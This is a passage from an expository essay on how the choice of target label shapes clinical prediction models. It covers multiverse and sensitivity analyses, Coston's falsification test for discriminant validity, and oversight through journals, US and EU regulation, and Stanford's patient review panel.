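where the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1, and the predictions R are on a common scale. If some weights would give a patient a place and others would not, the patient's selection is ambiguous. If every set of weights gives the same answer, it is stable. The share of ambiguous patients measures how much the choice of target matters. An optimisation program finds the best and worst rank each patient could have, so nobody has to try every mixture.

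Ranking patients by a mixture of the two labels can reveal patients whom a comparison of the two lists would miss. Someone who ranks 31st on both of the clinic's lists gets no place under either label, but might get one under a mixture, because many of the people ahead of them on one list are far behind them on the other.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to synthetic care management data with three labels: total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. Nearly 5% of patients were ambiguous. When they instead kept one label and considered all linear models that predicted it almost as well as the best one, ambiguity was only about 1% for chronic conditions and 2% for total cost. The formulas they cite divide the single-label figures by the number of places and the 5% by the number of patients. If they calculated the figures that way, the label matters even more than the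 comparison suggests.

When the programme had places for a tenth of the patients, more than half of those selected were stable, meaning they kept their place under every mixture. A hospital could defend selecting these patients without defending any particular label, but it would need a better explanation for selecting the others.

The mixture that selected the most Black patients gave 95% of the weight to chronic conditions and 5% to total cost. The same program can find the mixture that selects the fewest, so a hospital should be able to justify its weights. The method also assumes that every mixture is reasonable, even one based only on cost. Some of the ambiguity may therefore come from a label that the hospital ought to reject.

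### Running every defensible version

The label is only one of a team's choices. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to find out how much a result depends on the way researchers process their data. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapts it to machine learning. The team lists its decisions, including those it makes out of habit, and the reasonable options for each. It then builds a model for every combination, records each model's accuracy and fairness, and works out which decisions changed the results most.

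They tried this on American census data, predicting which low-income people under 65 had public health insurance. They varied nine decisions about the model, such as how to group ages, whether to drop small racial groups and where to set the cut-off, which gave 61,440 combinations.

Simson and colleagues also considered three decisions about how to test a finished model, which gave 28 ways of testing each model. For example, a tester could treat all minorities as one group or keep them separate, or use only people in Los Angeles. They compared racial groups' true positive rates and false positive rates, and used the larger gap as their measure of unfairness. The same model could get very different results depending on how they tested it. A developer could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing the test after seeing the results, which they call fairness hacking.

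Despite the number of combinations, every model in this study predicted the same label. A multiverse analysis won't reveal a wrong label unless the team varies the label too. The clinic could run a much smaller analysis with two labels, two prediction windows, two rules about previous visits and three ways of grouping diagnoses, for a total of 24 combinations. It could then count how many of them give each patient a place.

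The clinic should not use the count to decide who gets a place. Adding two more versions of the cost label would raise the count for patients with high costs, but the clinic would learn nothing new about who needs help.

### Putting limits on the error

Even when the records contain no better label, a team can calculate how wrong the existing one would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose a model flags 75 of 100 recorded cases of a disease in group A and 35 of 50 in group B, giving sensitivities of 75% and 70%. Suppose also that doctors found every case in group A but may have missed up to 20 in group B.

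If the model flagged none of those 20 people, its true sensitivity in group B is 35 out of 70, or 50%. If it flagged all of them, its sensitivity is 55 out of 70, or 79%. The model could therefore be much worse for group B or slightly better. If a review of patient records showed that doctors had missed at most five cases, the range would narrow to between 64% and 73%, and the model would be worse for group B anywhere in that range.

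Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automate such calculations for more complicated problems. The team draws a causal graph of how the records might be distorted, sets a limit on the size of the distortion and adds anything else it knows. A program then finds the lowest and highest values of a fairness measure that fit these assumptions. The program needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction, so an outside auditor could run it without the model's inputs.

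The study examined 14 datasets commonly used to study fairness. By its count, 69% used a questionable proxy as the label, 85% covered only a selected part of the population, and in 85% the institution's own policies could have changed the outcomes, as treatment does in a hospital. Every dataset had at least one of these problems. After allowing for realistic amounts of bias, the range of possible results was often too wide to show whether a model was fair.

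Comparisons between groups were most robust when they used the share of each group that a model flags, and least robust when they used positive predictive value. The share flagged depends less on the recorded outcome, which also makes it a weak measure of whether the model flagged the right people.

A wide range is still a useful result, because it shows that an audit cannot support a claim of fairness. This method is risky because the auditor sets the limits. An auditor who assumed without evidence that doctors had missed only five cases would also get the narrow range.

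### Coston's falsification test

A screening tool for depression might actually be detecting chronic pain, which often occurs alongside depression but may need different treatment. This would be a failure of discriminant validity, one of the aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for it.

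The team first names one or more permissible outcomes, P₁ to P_M, each a reasonable stand-in for a target that nobody can observe. It also names an impermissible outcome, Z, which the model should not be predicting. Z could be chronic pain, or a characteristic such as race. All the outcomes are yes-or-no. The loss for an outcome is the average error when the team predicts it from the model's score. The model has the required property, which Coston calls loss discriminance, if

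loss(Z) > loss(Pⱼ) for every j from 1 to M

A tool lacks the property if its loss for Z is no higher than its loss for at least one permissible outcome. A valid tool for depression can predict chronic pain to some extent, because the two often occur together, but it must predict depression better.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Using records set aside for this purpose, the team converts the score into a calibrated probability for each outcome separately. It uses p = 1 / (1 + exp(a × score + b)), with different values of a and b for each outcome.
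2. On new records, it calculates every patient's loss for each outcome. One option is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. This penalises confident mistakes heavily.
3. With one permissible outcome, the team subtracts that outcome's loss from the loss for Z and tests whether the differences tend to be above zero. With several, it ranks the losses within each patient from lowest to highest and takes the average rank of Z. It then checks whether this is higher than it would be if the outcomes were randomly shuffled within each patient. The average rank expected by chance is (M + 2) / 2.
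4. The model passes if a result this strong would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. The team applies stricter limits when it tests several models or several impermissible outcomes.

Coston tried the test on law school data. The model used applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three outcomes for 45.7% of people and better than all three for only 2.4%. It failed for race, recorded as white or non-white, which was predicted better than all three for 91% of people.

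A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either. Both models would have passed without the calibration in the first step. Their raw scores were designed for an outcome that occurs about 50% of the time, but 93% of the people in the data were white. The scores therefore looked like poor predictions of race even when they contained information about it.

A model that fails the test is not necessarily invalid. The procedure limits the chance of a wrong pass to 5%, but not the chance that a sound model fails, which is high when there are few records. Coston also tested COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict reoffending, with race as the impermissible outcome. COMPAS failed, but its p-value was 0.0255 and the limit, after adjusting for two tests, was 0.025, so the miss is too small to mean much.

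Calibration doesn't remove the effect of how common an outcome is, which is another reason for caution. Someone who knows nothing about individuals can get a log loss of about 0.25 by predicting a 93% chance of being white for everybody, but predicting a 50% chance of good grades for everybody gives 0.69, so race starts with a large advantage. The same happened with family income. The model could hardly identify people from the richest families, with an AUROC of 0.54, but it did not pass for income because only about 8% of people were in that category.

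The concern about race in the first model is still well founded. Its AUROC was 0.89 for race but between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permissible outcomes, and AUROC does not depend on how common an outcome is. The evidence against the model trained to hide race is weaker, because its scores were less correlated with race than with any of the permissible outcomes.

In medicine this problem could also produce false passes. Suppose the permissible outcome is admission, which happens to 10% of patients, and the impermissible outcome is living far from the hospital, which is true of half of them. A model that gave every patient the same score would pass, because its log loss would be 0.33 for admission and 0.69 for distance. A hospital can guard against this by first running the test on such a useless model.

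With several permissible outcomes, the test is also less strict than the definition. If Z ranked third of four for every patient, its average rank of 3 would be above the 2.5 expected by chance and the model would pass, even though it predicted Z better than one permissible outcome. A team that wants to meet the definition can test each permissible outcome separately and require the model to pass every test.

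If a model doesn't pass, Coston advises collecting more test data and then re-examining the target. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose, because one version is likely to pass by luck after enough attempts.

### Who decides what counts

Coston's test begins with a list of outcomes that somebody has already approved. If a hospital puts cost on that list, a model that predicts cost accurately may pass. The other tests depend on similar decisions about which labels are defensible and which measure of illness to trust.

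The clinic's audit can't show which patients to choose either. The 12 patients only on the cost list averaged $40,000 of care and three active conditions, while the 12 only on the illness list averaged $20,000 and five conditions. A director under pressure to cut spending might prefer the first group, and one who wants to reach the sickest patients would prefer the second. If the aim is instead to reach the patients a nurse would help most, they may be on neither list.

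In the emergency department that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors and nurses had to agree on which conditions they would not want to miss before anyone could count how many the triage rules had missed. Patients might also have included severe pain.

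## Who can require the choices to be shown and tested

A hospital can run many of these tests on its own records, but it may need the developer to say which label the model was trained on. Patients are rarely in a position to ask. Journal editors, funders, ethics committees, regulators and the hospital committees that approve new tools have some power to demand an answer. They usually ask for a written description. When they also ask for test results, the tests tend to use the developer's own label.

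### Journals, funders and ethics committees

In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) make the most direct request for information about labels. Their 29 STANDING Together recommendations draw on contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Under item 1.3f, dataset builders should explain who decided on the labels and how the labels were produced. They should also identify labels at high risk of bias, such as proxies and labels that depend on discretion. Under another item, anyone who uses the dataset should report how its original purpose differs from their own. If Epic had followed both items for its first sepsis model, it would have had to explain that the sepsis codes came from hospital bills.

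Item 1.3f requires only a description. Other items call for a test: developers name in advance the groups at risk of harm and report performance for each. But that test normally uses the same label, so it could miss the fault that item 1.3f is meant to reveal. The recommendations are also voluntary unless a funder or regulator makes them compulsory.

Companies may object that such details are trade secrets. Alderman and colleagues accept that commercial interests can conflict with openness, and suggest that a company can summarise its data without sharing them. If it can't provide the documentation, it should say so and explain why. Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding training records or a model's internal settings, which are expensive to produce, but a much weaker one for withholding the name of the label. A competitor would have learned little from knowing that a care management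 model predicted cost, since that was standard in the industry.

TRIPOD+AI (2024), a 27-item checklist, is the main reporting guideline for articles about prediction models. Authors who follow it define the outcome, explain why they chose it, and state whether they assessed it consistently across sociodemographic groups. This gives readers much of what they need to know about a label, but a poor choice that is clearly reported still meets the requirement. Other researchers can use PROBAST+AI (2025) to assess a finished study's participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis, and whether the model suits their own question. They work mainly from what the authors published, so they may miss problems the authors didn't report.

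Reporting a problem does not mean that anyone will fix it. In Kernahan and colleagues' review, three teams used labels that did not match their goals. All three discussed the mismatch in their articles but still went ahead.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* proposes ten questions that an editor can paste into a review form, and says what should follow from a bad answer. Reviewers would ask whether the proxy tracks the intended concept in every population the model will serve, and whether it could instead reflect access, cost, referral or workflow. They would also ask whether a negative label could mean that nobody tested the patient, what role a category such as race plays, and whether affected communities can contest the use of the data. The last question is whether the study's strongest claim goes beyond what its weakest link can support. Reviewers would ask all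 ten questions about studies that make claims about subgroups, equity, new populations, public health or clinical use, and only the last question about other work.

If the data support only a narrower claim, the authors should make that claim instead. If documentation is missing, the journal can accept the article on condition that the authors supply it. The journal should reject only clinical or subgroup claims that rest on a measure already known to fail in the intended population, since narrowing them would not help. Under this scheme, the back pain team could have published its technical comparison, but a reviewer would have made the team remove "suggesting optimal treatments" from the abstract.

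The proposal puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to use the data, which seems right because they know the data best. But a reviewer may accept a confident explanation when a test is needed. The article warns that people may mistake completed paperwork for proof that the data are sound, and acknowledges that many ethics committees and editorial teams lack the expertise to judge. It reports no trial of the questions, so nobody knows how often reviewers who use them would catch a bad label.

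*Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) presents CAPE, an intensive care checklist for an earlier stage, when a team is still deciding which problem to work on. Three of its six questions are about complexity. Can the team state one decision and its measure of success in a sentence? Can staff measure that success soon and reliably enough to judge the decision? Is the problem hard enough for clinicians to be unsure, but structured enough for software to help? The other three are about whether staff could act on a prediction in time, whether they would have acted anyway, and whether they would tolerate the expected number of useless alerts.

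One of their examples is an alert that predicts which patients will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. It does well on the first three questions. But suppose it flags a patient who looks well and whose vital signs staff already record every hour. Staff would have no reason to give more breathing support yet, so even a nearly perfect prediction would not change the patient's care. If a team can't agree on an answer, Vinnakota and colleagues suggest showing sample cases to clinicians or running a simulation, which would test the framing before anyone builds a model.

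But the team assesses its own answers and is encouraged but not required to publish them. The preference for outcomes that staff can measure quickly is also a value judgment. It makes sense in intensive care, but in the clinic with the nurse it would favour patients in crisis over those in slow decline. The six questions don't cover whether a label means the same thing for different groups of patients, so a model that predicts cost could pass.

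### The American model card and its repeal

Journals can't set requirements for software that a company sells without publishing a study. In the United States, a federal rule has covered some of this software. Since January 2025, it has required certified health record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so vendors had a strong reason to comply. The set of facts is known as a model card, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label.

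Besides descriptions, the rule required developers to provide measures of fairness, such as performance by demographic group, and a schedule for monitoring bias (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*). But developers would normally calculate these measures using the outcome they had chosen. They also had to describe the tool's output on the card, but they did not have to justify their choice of label. Epic could have described its first model's output as a risk of sepsis, and a hospital would have learned about the billing codes only if Epic had mentioned them in its account of the training data.

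The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has now abolished the model card. Its proposal of December 2025 would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. ONC scaled this back, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, and the final rule of October 2026 removes only 14. The model card is still among the cuts, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Under the official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), all but a few of the changes take effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication on 28 October, and the rest follow on 1 January 2027.

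According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC justified the proposal by citing the White House's deregulation policy and a lack of evidence that the cards were clinically useful. The point about evidence is partly fair, because it is hard to find a documented case in which a model card led a developer to change a label or a hospital to turn down a tool. But vendors had been providing the cards for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop them, which left little time to study their effects.

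In the best-documented change to a label, Optum worked on a new one after Obermeyer and colleagues had compared its scores with patients' later records. A model card would not have given them the scores or the records. The VA also changed its suicide model after outside criticism. These cases suggest that outside scrutiny does more than disclosure alone. But outsiders need to know what a model predicts before they can choose a useful test, and a model card is an easy way to tell them.

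Abolishing the card saves vendors work but may create more for hospitals, which must each now ask the same questions. A large health system can write the answers into its contracts, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask. In June, four months before ONC finalised the repeal, Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that health care organisations wanted more federal help evaluating AI tools.

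### Discrimination law and medical devices

Hospitals also have duties under discrimination law. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. Hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule does not require a particular test, and the department's Office for Civil Rights enforces it.

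A search for such inputs would have found the old kidney equation immediately. It would not have flagged the care management software for race, because race was not an input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital can't correct a problem it doesn't know about. Repealing the model card also makes the search harder, because the card was an obvious place for a hospital to look up a tool's inputs.

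The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand more from companies whose software counts as a medical device. They must state its intended use and, for many devices, submit evidence that it works before they can sell it. FDA guidance is not binding, but a draft from January 2025 recommends that companies explain how they established the correct answers used in testing and report performance for different groups of patients. FDA staff review the evidence to check whether a product is safe and effective for the use the company has stated, so the company still chooses what to predict. The public sees only a summary. Most AI devices reach the market because the FDA judges them equivalent to an earlier product, so a questionable label could pass from one product to the next.

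Much clinical software never goes through this review. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software that doesn't analyse medical images, as long as clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA interpreted the exemption more broadly in guidance issued in January 2026. A doctor who can see that age and blood pressure raised a patient's score has some basis for questioning it, but can't tell whether the model was trained to predict deaths or medical bills unless the developer says so.

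The rules for language models are less settled. In October 2026, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, published a response to an FDA request for advice on regulating devices that use generative AI.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses framing more directly. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires developers' data management to cover design choices, labelling and assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Their technical documentation must explain the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. A developer of care management software subject to these duties would have to record that it used cost to represent need, and an inspector could then ask whether cost did represent need for every group of patients. Developers must also examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, but the Act lets them choose how to test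 for these.

For AI in medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body usually checks the documentation before sale. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, developers mostly assess their own systems. Authorities can demand the documentation but must protect trade secrets. Hospitals get instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Patients have no general right to read the documentation, so they depend on an official or a hospital to notice a bad label.

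None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. There was a practical case for delay, because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. But the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Old labels could therefore stay in use for years, much as many hospitals kept the first Epic sepsis model after the second came out.

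### Hospital review and Stanford's patient panel

Hospitals can ask their own questions before they install a tool. Stanford Health Care requires a review of every proposed use of AI. *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages, the first of which covers the tool's purpose and goals. A university group called HEAL-AI carries out the review's ethical assessment. According to its page *Our Process*, HEAL-AI interviews eight to ten people about each tool, including the people proposing it, the staff who would use it and patients, and aims to finish within 30 days. An executive committee then decides whether to go ahead. HEAL-AI says its reports "sometimes" help the organisation refuse a tool, but gives no figures.

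HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describes ten paid patient volunteers who joined in autumn 2024 and were trained in the basics of AI. Every couple of months, four of them discuss a tool after reading a plain explanation of what it does and how well it works. The whole panel can then suggest changes to the draft report. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports 14 patients and monthly meetings, so the panel may have grown.

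The panel discusses how a tool should divide its errors between false positives and false negatives, a judgment behind every alert threshold. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) write in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* that American health care organisations largely exclude patients from decisions about AI. After a year, the four writers, two of whom are patients on the panel, judge that its advice has been useful and has not delayed assessments.

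There is some evidence that the panel has changed decisions. Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes the news site STAT as reporting that patients were "reshaping tech decisions" on matters from missed diagnoses to overnight blood draws. The article does not describe any tool before and after the panel's advice, and most published accounts come from people involved in the programme. A panel that meets when a tool is nearly ready probably influences how staff use it more than what it predicts.

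A British committee can step in sooner because it oversees proposals to develop health care AI as well as to use it. Understanding Patient Data reports that patients sit on this committee, the Data Allocation Committee of the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, with clinicians, scientists and data protection experts, and that it had been overseeing proposals for four years. A committee that reviews a project before development can ask about the label while it is still easy to change.

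Few hospitals have Stanford's resources, which include its own data scientists and outside funding for the ethics work. To help others, the group has published the interview materials and sample reports listed in HEAL-AI's *Resources*, including a report on software that estimates whether an appeal against an insurer's refusal will succeed. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*, the team is also writing a guide to types of tool that raise similar problems, partly for smaller and poorer institutions. Hospitals can share some of this work because a product often has the same label at every hospital. Thresholds are harder to share because they depend on a hospital's patients and how many alerts its staff can handle.

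It is also debatable whether a dozen volunteers have the right to speak for everyone else. Stanford recruited them from an existing programme for patients and families, so they are unlikely to include people who rarely get to see a doctor, the same people a label such as cost tends to miss. But without a panel, developers and managers would make the same value judgments with less advice. The panel only makes recommendations, so its influence depends on whether the executive committee listens. If the committee had to explain why it rejected patients' advice, outsiders could at least learn its reasons, which they could not do for the five-year limit in the liver score.

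### Labels that describe a model's values

A panel can discuss a tool that makes one kind of prediction, but it can't review every question a hospital might put to a language model. University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* introduces a paper led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School that proposes a label for such systems, called Values In the Model. In one of the paper's examples, a system set up for a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI for a 60-year-old man with back pain, while one set up for an insurer recommends waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, and the man couldn't tell from either one whose interests had influenced it.

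On the label, the developer would state whether it had designed or trained the system to favour a particular point of view. The label would also report results from testers, who would give the system a library of cases in which values conflict and compare its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. A hospital might learn, for instance, that a model's answers usually agree with those of most insurers and disagree with those of most patients, which an accurate model card could leave out.

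When *The Value Sensitivity Gap* appeared in March 2026, the data needed to fill in these labels did not exist. The data will be difficult to produce because estimates of a model's values can change depending on who tags the answer options, as Chandak and colleagues found. A label giving an exact percentage for a model's respect for autonomy would therefore look more precise than it was. A broad statement, such as "this model seldom accepts a patient's refusal of treatment", would probably be more reliable.

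A hospital's own instructions can also change a model's answers, so testers would need to examine the version the hospital has installed. Developers might train their models on the test cases, deliberately or not, so the proposal includes replacing the cases from time to time.

The people who choose the cases and comparison groups would have considerable influence over what the label shows. Even a well-made label would leave the hardest decisions open. In another of the paper's examples, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to tube-feed her against her will. Of the clinicians asked, 53% prioritized preventing harm and 47% prioritized her autonomy. A label could warn the hospital that a model nearly always recommends tube-feeding, but her doctors would still have to decide whether to tube-feed her.
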